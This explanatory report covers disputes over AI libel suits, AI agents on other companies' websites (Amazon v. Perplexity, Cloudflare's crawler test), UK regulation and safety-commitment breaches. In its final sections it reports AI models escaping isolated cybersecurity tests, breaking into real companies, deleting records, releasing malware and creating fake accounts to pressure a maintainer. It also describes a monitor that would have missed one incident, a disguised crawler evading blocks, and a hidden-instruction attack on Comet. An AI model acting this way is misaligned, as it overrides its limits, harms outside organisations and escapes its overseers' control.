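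Starbuck still has a lot to prove. At this stage a Delaware judge has to accept his allegations if they are possible, and some are weak. Google's AI produced both his figure of 2,843,917 people who received falsehoods about him and the "admission" that Google had deliberately engineered it to harm him. Both could be false, like the criminal records it invented. The notices are much better evidence, but the court has not seen their text.

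Keene says he first complained to Google on 27 May 2025 and that the company apologised privately and blamed an unknown error. His amended complaint alleges that an AI Overview still described him as serving a life sentence on 15 June 2026. A federal judge let part of his case proceed in September 2026. Bot Mutiny reports that the parties in this case also dispute whether users saw a disclaimer.

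Only the Munich judges have made a finding on this point. The publishers' lawyers wrote to Google on 2 February 2026. Google replied from its complaints address that it could not process the letter and directed them to an online form, which they used. On 10 February a search still produced much the same accusations, and two weeks later Google asked for more information.

Google could have switched off AI Overviews for searches that included the publishers' name and left the ordinary results in place. That would not have required removing the falsehood from the model, which Google might say no engineer can reliably do in eight days. The public loses much less from a name filter there than from one in ChatGPT, which leaves the user with no answer at all.

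Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, may have the strongest American case. It sued Google in March 2025 because AI Overviews falsely reported that the state's attorney general had sued the company. Unlike Walters, who could show no loss, Wolf River has named cancelled contracts, one worth $150,000, and puts its 2024 losses at $24.7 million. It also appears not to be a public figure, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) points out, so it should not have to prove actual malice to win. The latest known ruling, in January 2026, sent the case back to state court because Google had missed a deadline for moving it to federal court. No court is known to have ruled on the claim itself.

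### A senator, an advocacy group and a little-known businessman

Blackburn got a product change within hours. noyb's complaint for Holmen has produced no known decision in more than 20 months, and the improvement he got came before noyb filed it. Sergii Grybniak, a little-known cryptocurrency entrepreneur, says AI from Google and X falsely reported that a court had found he committed fraud, and continued to do so after he told the companies. He has sued both, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (2026).

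The companies' responses may depend on how easy each objection was to meet, as well as on how powerful the objector was. Google could easily remove Gemma from one website, whereas AI Overviews are a central part of its search engine. Grybniak's complaint is also harder to check. The US Securities and Exchange Commission did accuse him of fraud, and a court did find that he had broken a registration rule, so somebody at Google or X would have had to read the rulings to see the mistake. Starbuck has a large following and got an immediate response from a Google employee, yet he says the falsehoods continued for almost two years.

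Volokh counted Grybniak's two lawsuits as the eighth and ninth of their kind in American courts, which is too few cases to separate the effect of status from the effect of cost. Many people presumably never find out that a model has described them falsely, because someone else sees the answer. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* reports that Wolf River's sales staff learned of the false claims only when they asked customers why they had cancelled.

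## AI agents on other companies' websites and apps

Website owners object to what AI agents do on their sites, such as logging in to a customer's account and placing an order. Unlike most other objectors, an owner who recognises an agent can try to block it without going to a regulator or a court. Much of the argument has therefore been about whether an AI company must make its agent recognisable.

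### How a website recognises an AI agent

When a browser requests a page, it sends the website a line of text called a user-agent string, which normally names the browser, its version and the operating system. An AI company can add its agent's name to the string, and the site can then allow the agent, limit it to certain pages or block it. This works only if software makers are honest, because they decide what the string contains. Browser makers have copied parts of one another's strings since the 1990s, mostly so that websites would send their users the full version of a page.

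A different system covers crawlers, programs that automatically collect web pages, usually for a search engine or an AI company. A site's owner can publish a file called robots.txt that lists which crawlers may fetch which pages, but crawlers can ignore it. Owners can also block the internet addresses a crawler uses, or try to identify it by its technical quirks, known as its fingerprint.

Comet, a web browser from the AI search company Perplexity, has an optional assistant that can shop for users. In a passage of its complaint reproduced by Educated Guesswork, Amazon accused Perplexity of falsely identifying the assistant's activity as coming from Google Chrome. The similarity to Chrome proves little by itself, because Comet uses Chromium, the open-source software behind Chrome, and many Chromium-based browsers identify themselves to websites in almost the same way. But Amazon had asked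 Perplexity to show when the assistant was acting, and Perplexity refused. SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026) notes that Amazon said this label would let it block the assistant, so Perplexity had an obvious reason not to add one.

### Amazon's warnings and Perplexity's replies

Amazon first complained to Perplexity on 19 November 2024, according to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*. The complaint concerned Buy with Pro, a feature that let Perplexity's paying subscribers order goods from Amazon. Perplexity placed the orders through a few Amazon accounts that it managed, which could make it hard for customers to return their purchases. Amazon says Perplexity agreed to stop, and to keep AI agents out of the store unless the two companies reached terms.

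If Amazon describes that promise correctly, Perplexity broke it when it released Comet in July 2025. A promise about AI agents in general would cover Comet, even though Perplexity could argue that Comet avoids the problem with returns by working in the customer's own account. Amazon warned Perplexity again and then blocked Comet's fingerprint. Perplexity responded with a software update that evaded the block, according to the allegations summarised in IAPP's *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability*.

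On 31 October 2025 Amazon sent a cease-and-desist letter to Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas. In it, Amazon (2025) cited risks to customers' trust, data and shopping experience, and complained that Perplexity had repeatedly refused to identify Comet.

Perplexity responded on 4 November with a blog post titled "Bullying is Not Innovation". The company argued that software used to be a tool but "is also becoming labor: an assistant, an employee, an agent", as quoted in TipRanks' *Perplexity says will not be intimidated by Amazon*. On this view, Amazon was denying customers the right to have someone act for them. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Amazon Threatens Perplexity to Back Off from Its Shopping Site* reports that Perplexity also distinguished such agents from crawlers and scrapers, because an agent works for one user.

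The comparison with an employee only partly supports Perplexity's case, because a shop can turn away a customer's employee too. Amazon preferred a comparison with food delivery apps, which it said operate openly and respect a restaurant's decision whether to take part. It told Digital Commerce 360 (2025) that it had "repeatedly requested that Perplexity remove Amazon from the Comet experience".

Both companies had money at stake. Perplexity wanted people to use its browser, and Amazon earns money from ads that a shopping agent can skip. Amazon also has its own shopping assistant, Rufus, which had more than 300 million users in 2025 and generated nearly $12 billion in additional annualised sales, according to PPC Land's *Perplexity fights back*. Amazon's security concerns may still have been sincere, but it wasn't a neutral judge of whether customers needed another company's assistant.

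Amazon sued on the day of Perplexity's post. Its main allegations, summarised in Semafor's *Perplexity cries ‘bully’ over Amazon’s legal threats* (2025), were that Perplexity had improperly entered customers' accounts and disguised its agent as a human shopper.

### The injunction of March 2026

Amazon's letter could have had more legal effect than most cease-and-desist letters. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, decided *Facebook v. Power Ventures* in 2016. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that the court let Facebook withdraw a company's access even though users had given the company their permission and passwords. Once Facebook had sent a cease-and-desist letter, the company broke the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, by continuing to enter the site.

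Judge Maxine Chesney followed similar reasoning on 9 March 2026, when she granted Amazon a preliminary (temporary) injunction. She found that Amazon would probably win because it had not authorised Perplexity's access, even if its customers had. WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) reports that she also thought the question was close.

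The injunction was due to take effect on 17 March, but the Ninth Circuit paused it during Perplexity's appeal, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported that day. Perplexity therefore never had to remove Comet's assistant from Amazon under it.

### Why the appeals court sided with Perplexity

On 4 August 2026 three judges cancelled the injunction. A private claim under this part of the federal anti-hacking law has five elements, listed in Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*. Amazon had to show that it was likely to prove all of them, and the appeal turned on the first:

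| What Amazon had to prove | How it applied to Comet |
|---|---|
| Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer | The appeals court thought Amazon would probably fail, because the user did this |
| It had no authorisation, or exceeded what it had | Amazon had refused, though its customers had agreed |
| It obtained information by doing so | The assistant sent Perplexity pictures of what the user's browser displayed |
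| The information came from a "protected computer" | The term includes computers used in commerce between US states, such as Amazon's servers |
| The loss came to at least $5,000 within a year | Judge Chesney had thought Amazon likely to prove its whole claim, including this |

The court's answer depended on how Comet works. Suppose a user asks the assistant to add a kettle to their Amazon basket. The browser on the user's computer requests the page from Amazon and displays it. The assistant then sends a screenshot of the page to Perplexity's servers, which work out the next step and send back an instruction. The assistant carries out the instruction in the user's browser. This can repeat until the kettle is in the basket, but Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly.

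From this the judges concluded that Perplexity itself did not access Amazon's computers. They then considered whether Perplexity had used the assistant as a tool to access them. They decided that the assistant was the user's tool, and that sending it instructions did not by itself mean Perplexity was accessing the computers. The assistant could not be the one accessing them either, because the law applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, and that word means a person or a company.

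The judges also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve real ambiguities in a criminal law against liability. The anti-hacking law creates crimes as well as private claims. If Perplexity's access was illegal, a customer who asked Comet to buy a kettle might have helped commit a crime, and the judges doubted that Congress intended this. Amazon's claim under California's equivalent law failed for much the same reason. That law defines access more broadly, but it also focuses on the person who gains or causes the access.

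Amazon's evidence of harm did not persuade the judges either. Amazon argued that the assistant might not choose the best product or price, but the judges expected users to blame the assistant for that. They also found Amazon's evidence of a cybersecurity risk limited. Judge Milan Smith wrote that blocking the assistant would leave consumers with less choice and "needlessly limit development" of a new technology.

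The ruling is a sensible reading of a 1986 anti-hacking law but a less convincing account of who controls the agent. According to Stockopedia, Judge Eric Tung suggested during oral argument that perhaps "the user is giving the key to Perplexity", which then goes in. Perplexity's servers determine each step the agent takes, and the steps would be the same if the servers contacted Amazon directly. The court's distinction gives AI companies a reason to route an agent through the user's computer, even though doing so may not make the agent safer or more honest.

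### What the ruling left open

The judges' decision covers two anti-hacking laws and the way Comet's assistant worked with Amazon. They wrote that they "do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI". The result might be different for an agent that has more autonomy or whose maker's servers contact the website directly. Because the appeal concerned a preliminary injunction, the judges decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win on these claims, and the lawsuit continues.

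Amazon could also allege that Perplexity interfered with its property or its contracts, or that it broke copyright law's ban on getting around technical protections. In a footnote, the judges said Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service for users. Ropes & Gray illustrate the importance of such terms with the case of hiQ, a data company that won an anti-hacking ruling against LinkedIn over collecting public profiles. A court later found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction against hiQ.

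Terms of service might put the customer at risk instead of the AI company, because if the user is the one accessing Amazon, the user may also be the one breaking its rules. Law professor Eric Goldman asks where this leaves Comet's users in comments published with McCarthy (2026), *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*. Amazon could presumably close their accounts, but that would penalize its own customers for the way they shop.

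In August, Amazon asked the Ninth Circuit to reconsider its ruling. It argued that the ruling had weakened owners' ability to set terms for "potentially destructive AI agents", according to MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*. The Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, supported the request. It said the judges had overlooked evidence of Perplexity's control over the assistant and created "profound uncertainty" about when an agent's operator is responsible, according to MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026).

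The court refused on 10 September, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported the next day. The case is back with the district court, and no later ruling was known as of early December. Perplexity has so far won by refusing to comply. It gave reasons and let a court examine them only after it had spent months working around Amazon's objection.

### Cloudflare's test of crawlers

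Cloudflare, which provides security and other services to millions of websites, accused Perplexity of disguising its software before Amazon did. On 4 August 2025 it published a test of how Perplexity collected web pages. Some Cloudflare customers had complained that Perplexity was still reading their sites after they had banned its crawlers in robots.txt and blocked them by name.

Cloudflare set up several new websites that no search engine had listed and gave each a robots.txt file banning all crawlers. It then asked Perplexity's search service about the sites and got detailed answers about their content. Cloudflare reported that when a site blocked Perplexity's declared crawler, a second program fetched the page, using a user-agent string that imitated Chrome on a Mac and IP addresses outside Perplexity's published list. Across its network, Cloudflare attributed 20 to 25 million requests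 a day to the declared crawler and 3 to 6 million to the disguised one.

Cloudflare ran the same test on OpenAI's ChatGPT, whose software read the robots.txt file and stopped. When Cloudflare removed the ban from the file but showed a blocking page, the software stopped again, and Cloudflare saw no second attempt under another name. Cloudflare took Perplexity off its list of verified bots and began blocking Perplexity's disguised crawler for its customers.

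Perplexity called the report a sales pitch and said that the disguised program wasn't its own. It argued that Cloudflare had confused Perplexity with BrowserBase, an outside service that runs browsers for many companies. Perplexity said it made fewer than 45,000 requests a day through BrowserBase. It also argued, as it later did against Amazon, that a crawler builds up a store of pages in advance, whereas its agent fetches a page because a user has just asked about it.

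Misattributed BrowserBase traffic could explain the millions of daily requests, because it is easy to attribute a shared service's traffic to the wrong customer. It explains the small test less well. Nobody had publicised the new websites, and Perplexity's answers described their contents soon after Cloudflare asked about them. If BrowserBase fetched those pages, it presumably did so for Perplexity. Cloudflare has a commercial interest because it sells tools that block AI crawlers. It did not publish enough data for others to check its traffic figures, but anyone with a new website could repeat the basic test.

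The distinction between an agent and a crawler is a better argument, because a person who asks about one page is doing something close to ordinary browsing. But ChatGPT was also answering a user's question in Cloudflare's test, and it still obeyed robots.txt. OpenAI moved towards Perplexity's position in December 2025, when it changed its documentation to say that robots.txt rules may not apply when a user starts the request. Its good result therefore reflects its policy at the time of the test, and a new test might go differently.

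The Ninth Circuit's reasoning about Comet might not protect the requests Cloudflare described, because they did not come from the user's own computer. But the sites in Cloudflare's test were public, and in the hiQ case the same court held that collecting public data is not access "without authorization". Perplexity might therefore have a defence under the anti-hacking law in both disputes, for different reasons, whether or not it was honest with the websites' owners.

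### The Doubao phone

App owners in China stopped a similar agent within days, without a lawsuit. On 1 December 2025 ByteDance released a preview of a phone assistant, based on its chatbot Doubao, on a handset made by its partner ZTE. A user could ask it to compare prices in several shopping apps, and it would read the screen and tap the buttons itself. ZTE had given the assistant deep access to the phone's operating system, so it could do this without each app developer's agreement.

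Users soon reported that WeChat, Tencent's messaging and payment app, was logging them out or warning them about unusual activity. Alibaba's shopping and payment apps and some banking apps also restricted phones running the assistant. Tencent indicated that it had taken no special action and that the assistant had probably triggered existing security checks. This is plausible because software that taps buttons by itself looks much like the programs fraudsters use. WeChat's restrictions would also have benefited Tencent, which competes with ByteDance in AI.

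On about 3 December, ByteDance removed the assistant's ability to operate WeChat. Two days later it announced it would also restrict the assistant in banking and payment apps, some games, and apps where people could use it to collect rewards automatically. It denied that the assistant was hacking anything, saying that users had to give permission and that the assistant returned control to them for payments and identity checks. ByteDance also asked for clearer industry rules, so that apps would not reject reasonable uses of AI altogether.

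None of the app owners is known to have sent ByteDance a formal demand, so their refusal was technical and not strictly a formal objection. It still got a faster result than Amazon's warnings, letter and lawsuit. ByteDance could perhaps have released an update to evade the checks, as Perplexity allegedly did. But a phone that puts its owner's WeChat account at risk is almost unsellable in China, whereas a browser that Amazon blocks is still useful for the rest of the web. ByteDance also has many apps of its own and might not want other companies' agents operating them.

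### The user's choice of tool and the owner's right to refuse

People already use software that changes how they deal with a website, such as password managers, ad blockers and screen readers for the blind, and nobody expects them to ask each site for permission first. There is a good case for treating agents the same way when they compare prices for someone with little time or fill in forms for someone with a disability. EFF, an American digital rights group that filed a brief supporting Perplexity, says large companies too often use the anti-hacking law to bully people who build such tools. The Knight First Amendment Institute argues that a broad reading of the law would also threaten journalists and researchers who study online platforms with tools that work through volunteers' accounts.

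Website owners also have good reasons to refuse agents. They pay for the servers, deal with mistaken orders and have to tell honest customers from fraudsters. Agents can also be tricked. In August 2025 Brave, which makes a rival browser, showed that instructions hidden in a web page could make Comet open a user's email and reveal a login code. Amazon's evidence on security may have been thin, but the risk was real, and models have since broken into real companies' systems during security tests. Small publishers may also lose the visits that fund their articles if agents read those articles on people's behalf.

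Goldman doubts there is an easy answer. If every website could make its wishes legally binding, ordinary people might have to check each site's terms before visiting it. But Amazon had made its wishes very clear to a company that understood them, and he asks why the law shouldn't support Amazon.

Website owners seem to have the strongest case for requiring agents to identify themselves. This burdens users little and lets a shop investigate a suspicious order or limit the agent to safe tasks. The case for a complete ban is weaker, especially for a dominant shop that offers its own assistant, because its customers can't easily go elsewhere and it gains from keeping rivals out. But identification makes a ban easy, since a shop can block every agent that identifies itself. Perplexity's refusal to identify its agent was therefore understandable, but it also meant that Perplexity decided the dispute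 in its own favour. A rule could require agents to identify themselves and require large platforms to give a good reason for turning one away. Neither the Ninth Circuit's ruling nor the settlement of sorts between ByteDance and the Chinese apps created anything like this.

### The UK regulators and Meta's Muse

British regulators have tried to deal with AI agents before they become common. Four of them work together in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF): Ofcom, the Information Commission (ICO), the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). On 30 October 2026 they published a joint statement, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy*, on how existing law applies to personal AI agents.

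They followed it on 16 November with a letter about what they expected from companies launching these products. They wrote that some firms had engaged early and constructively, but that engagement "has not been consistently early or open across the relevant regulators" (quoted in Loosemore, 2026, *Latest Agentic Score*). The quoted sentence doesn't name the firms that held back. The regulators addressed the letter to the Chancellor and other ministers, according to the DRCF (2026), so it wasn't a formal objection to any company. But they published it, and ministers can propose new laws, so the letter was also a kind of warning to companies.

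Meta launched its personal agent, Muse, in Britain eight days later. It had told the CMA about its plans several weeks in advance, and the regulator raised concerns about whether Meta's terms respected consumers' legal rights. On launch day, the CMA (2026) said that Meta had changed the terms "to make them fairer for consumers" and that discussions were continuing. The ICO's *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026) says Meta also agreed to a voluntary monitoring and reporting scheme with the ICO, the data protection regulator. The scheme is meant to let the ICO examine the technology and users' experience of it as Muse develops.

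Meta made these concessions in response to the regulators, and it made at least the first of them before anyone in Britain could use the product. That compares well with OpenAI, which began checking ages in Italy only after the Garante had suspended ChatGPT. But Meta was under some legal pressure. Since April 2025 the CMA has been able to rule that a company has broken consumer law and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover, without going to court. Meta also had a commercial reason to cooperate, because it was launching a product that needs people's trust and data in a country where it already has a large business.

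Outsiders can't judge how much Meta gave up, because the CMA did not say which terms had changed and the ICO did not describe what Meta must report or what happens if it stops. Neither regulator approved Muse, and both said Meta remains responsible for obeying the law. The CMA also promised to review how the agent works in practice. The regulators have set up an online form where people can describe their experience with Muse or other agents. The form may reveal problems Meta doesn't report, although users will notice a wrong purchase much more easily than a misuse of their data.

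The News International's *Meta's Muse launch in Britain puts AI agents under UK regulatory spotlight* (2026) reports that the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) told technology firms to work out whether their agents provide regulated services, such as financial advice or payments. A firm can't avoid financial rules by calling itself a technology provider. These rules could become a problem for an agent that buys things, because the more a user lets it do alone, the closer it may come to handling payments or recommending a loan.

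The CMA's statement covers the relationship between an agent's supplier and its users. The CMA asks suppliers to explain risks clearly and give people easy control over what the agent can do. The statement doesn't cover whether a shop must give Muse access, so a British version of Amazon's dispute with Perplexity would still depend largely on contracts and on who can block whom.

The British government also runs websites, so it will face the same question. Loosemore, who helped to set up Britain's Government Digital Service, complains that no senior official has published a position on agents that use public services on citizens' behalf. He worries that technology companies will set the rules by default if the government waits. A shopper whose agent can't use Amazon can buy from another shop, but there is only one place to claim a state benefit, and a mistake there could leave someone without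 income.

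## Objections that a company broke its own safety rules

Some outsiders hold an AI company to rules that it wrote or signed itself, whereas Ofcom, the CMA and the other British regulators hold AI agents to laws that Parliament passed. DeepSeek and Clearview dismissed European privacy law as overreach by a foreign authority, but a company can't easily say that about a rule it wrote or signed. It can still argue about what the rule means, as Google and OpenAI both did.

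### Google's late safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google was one of 16 companies that agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. According to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, they promised to publish how they would measure severe risks from their most advanced models. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep those risks below limits they had set, and to explain "how, if at all, external actors, such as governments" helped to assess the risks. Fortune (2025) notes that companies could keep some details from the public, but should then share them with their home government.

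Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a safety report. It published a short model card (a developer's description of a model and its tests) 22 days later, with only a brief section on safety. Google added detailed test results on 28 April. In the new version, it mentioned "third-party external testers" but didn't name them or say whether they included the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government's testing body.

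On 29 August, 60 members of the UK's parliaments and assemblies accused Google DeepMind of "a troubling breach of trust". The campaign group PauseAI organised and published their open letter, *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), in which they asked the lab to treat any publicly accessible model as deployed, give a timetable for future safety reports, and state which outside testers examined each model and when.

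Google replied through the press. A spokesperson said the company was keeping its public commitments and that AISI and other outside testers had checked Gemini 2.5 (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). Google told TIME that the other testers included Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. This disclosure met part of the third demand, five months after the release. Google also said it had given AISI the model only after 25 March, so the government's testers had not seen it before the public did. The company is not known to have accepted the definition of deployment or the timetable.

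In April 2025 Tulsee Doshi, a senior manager at Google, defended the delay by saying that the release was "experimental", that Google had already run safety tests, and that a model card would come with the full launch. A shorter report might be reasonable for a limited trial, but a few days before she spoke Google had opened this one to all its free users, who number in the hundreds of millions.

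The charge that Google kept silent about outside testers is stronger than the charge that its report was late. PauseAI argues in its background paper that the late report violated only the "spirit" of one commitment, but that Google "explicitly violated" the commitment on outside testers by refusing to answer journalists' questions. Google's later answer supports this, because it suggests that the testers' names were never too sensitive to publish.

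The signatories could not force Google to act, and no British law required such reports. Peter Kyle, who became technology secretary, had said during the 2024 election campaign that he would "require" leading companies to share their safety tests, but the government reportedly delayed its plans for AI regulation. No official follow-up to the letter is publicly known.

Google may also have been unlucky to be the target. PauseAI UK's director told TIME that the group chose it because DeepMind is based in London. OpenAI had taken 22 days to publish a safety report for its Deep Research tool, as long as Google took to publish its first model card, and xAI had published none for Grok 4. OpenAI had also declined to write one for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model". That reasoning, like Google's use of "experimental", let the company decide when its promise applied.

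### OpenAI's framework and California's SB 53

California has since made some of these promises enforceable. SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI companies to publish and follow a safety framework, and prohibits misleading statements about whether they do. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, explains that the framework must cover catastrophic risks, meaning incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. Each company still writes its own framework and can change it.

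OpenAI's Preparedness Framework commits the company to adding safeguards before it releases a model that it rates "high" risk in an area such as cybersecurity, according to Fortune (2026). In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software and the first it had rated high risk for cybersecurity.

Within days, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken both its framework and the law. The group argued that the high rating triggered a second set of safeguards, against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. OpenAI had apparently not put these in place. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* treats the release as part of a pattern in which companies set aside commitments that conflict with releasing a model.

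OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous", but said the extra safeguards were necessary only for a model that combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, which is the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex, based on its tests and the views of its internal experts. It had set out this interpretation in the safety report it published with the model.

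That reading is possible, and sensible as policy, since a model that can't act for long without supervision has fewer chances to cause trouble by itself. But OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests. It was more cautious when it faced similar uncertainty about hacking. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* states that the company had no "definitive evidence" that the model reached the high threshold for cybersecurity, but treated the model as if it had. If OpenAI had been equally cautious about autonomy, it would have added the safeguards.

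Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the criteria didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. This seems fair even if OpenAI's reading is correct, because a safety framework gives little protection if the company that wrote it can decide what it means on launch day. Courts often interpret unclear contract terms against the party that drafted them, but it is unknown whether a California court would treat a safety framework the same way.

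Only a regulator can impose a penalty for the alleged breach, and the penalty could run into millions of dollars. The California attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws, but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No enforcement action has become public since. The Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, called the alleged breach especially embarrassing because the law only requires a company to adopt a plan of its choice, be honest about it and follow it.

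### AI models that entered real companies' systems

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated security test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), this disclosure prompted the company to search its own records. Anthropic began the search and stopped its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, and by the next day it had found three similar cases among 141,006 test runs.

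Anthropic had asked its models to break into fictional companies and told them they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside firm that built the tests, had left the models connected to it. Anthropic notified Irregular and the three affected organisations on 27 July and published its account three days later. The two organisations it had reached by then had not noticed the incidents, although the earliest dated from April.

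Those organisations could not have objected, because they didn't know what had happened. People whom a chatbot describes falsely to somebody else are in a similar position, except that here the company came forward. Anthropic checked the records only after a competitor was embarrassed, though it then acted quickly. It acknowledged that it and Irregular could have reviewed them more thoroughly before then.

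The first search also missed a case. In August, while it was gathering records for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, Anthropic found test runs that the search had overlooked, and among them a fourth intrusion, from January. It then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. The decision to bring in an outsider had therefore improved the disclosure before the outsider began work. By 9 September, Anthropic had notified everyone affected and published a second, longer assessment:

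| Model | Effect on outsiders | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Entered one company's systems in four test runs, downloaded user data and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real, and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Released malicious software that ran on 15 outside systems, and entered a security company's database | Kept concluding that it was in a simulation |
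| An internal research model | Broke into one company's systems | Stopped after realising that they were real |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into third parties' systems | Anthropic has not yet studied this case in the same depth |

The second assessment contradicted much of the first. In July, Anthropic had described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, meaning a failure to get a model to behave as its developers intend. It said the models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models had disregarded evidence that they were not in a simulation and pursued their tasks recklessly. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said.

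In its July post, Anthropic expressed "cautious optimism" because the research model, the newest of the three, had stopped the attack by itself. But when researchers later reran the model from points in the same test, it usually continued the attack. The July post also did not mention the deleted records.

*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays Calvin's criticism that Anthropic gave its early explanation to Congress, blaming the misconfiguration "rather than evidence of misaligned goals", and later walked this back. The affected companies needed to know about the intrusions at once, and a first account published quickly is likely to contain mistakes. But Anthropic could have reported the intrusions in July without explaining them so favourably.

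In its favour, the company corrected itself in public and released the full record of the Mythos 5 case so others could check its analysis. It also published unflattering results. In a simulated version of that test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models still behaved similarly about 30% of the time. One of Anthropic's new monitoring systems, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to conclude that no real harm was taking place.

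Meta and Google also confirmed intrusions. A Meta model had entered another company's systems during testing, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026), and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had entered three. On 4 August, Britain's AISI disclosed a further case, from its own test of Mythos 5. The testers had deliberately allowed internet access, and the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI said no harm resulted. Anthropic later called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

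Anthropic suspended outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models until it had new rules for the firms that run them. Under these rules, described in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), tests should have no internet access by default, and testers should verify this beforehand, tell the model which systems it may access, and watch it while it works. Anthropic also built a system that blocks attempts to leave a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. Most of these measures are ordinary precautions, and the company admitted it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the setup of the test environment.

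### METR's reviews and access for outside assessors

Anthropic publishes regular reports on how dangerous it thinks its models are. In the August 2026 edition, it raised one rating from "very low" to "low" and cited the intrusions, according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026). Anthropic has an obvious conflict of interest in grading itself. Its *Risk Report* (2026) includes a review by Claude, but that review is hardly independent because Anthropic developed Claude.

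METR's reviews are a better check. In May 2026, METR (2026) concluded that the previous report did not adequately support its claim that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from models automating research. METR then reviewed two parts of the August report.

The first, on misalignment, came out on 20 October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophic harm had been low in July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on Anthropic's safeguards and training. Limited capability becomes a weaker reassurance as models improve. They also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would reveal it if the risk were higher.

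Jurkovic and his colleagues had read examples that Anthropic left out of the published report, and these made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. There may be good security reasons to keep such examples private, but someone who read the whole published report would have come away with too favourable an impression of the monitoring.

The second review appeared on 5 November and concerned the use of AI to speed up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic sets that threshold itself, and had updated its threshold for automated AI research since its last risk report. As in OpenAI's dispute with the Midas Project, the difficulty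 is that the developer writes the test, applies it and can revise it.

By then Anthropic had announced closer access for METR. On 15 October it said that six METR staff would get access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. In mid-November OpenAI followed with four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms vary a good deal:

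| Arrangement | What the assessors can see | What the company can do about publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR's misalignment review, October 2026 | Only Anthropic's internal risk report | Veto it or redact any part |
| METR's automated research review, November 2026 | A private version of the report and extensive other non-public data | Redact non-public information, though METR can disclose that this happened and whether it mattered |
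| METR's investigation of Anthropic's test intrusions | Test records, and staff who may share confidential information | Anthropic's September post does not set out publication terms |
| METR's six staff at Anthropic | Access similar to an employee's | Require narrow redactions, but not veto a report |
| OpenAI's four assessors | Whatever falls within each one's agreed scope | Redact confidential information and ask for delays |

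Anthropic did not use its veto in October. Jurkovic and colleagues stated that the company removed nothing, and that its feedback led to small changes in wording and method but did not change their conclusions. The right to disclose redactions is also valuable, because readers can tell whether a conclusion rests on evidence they can't see. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, included a similar statement.

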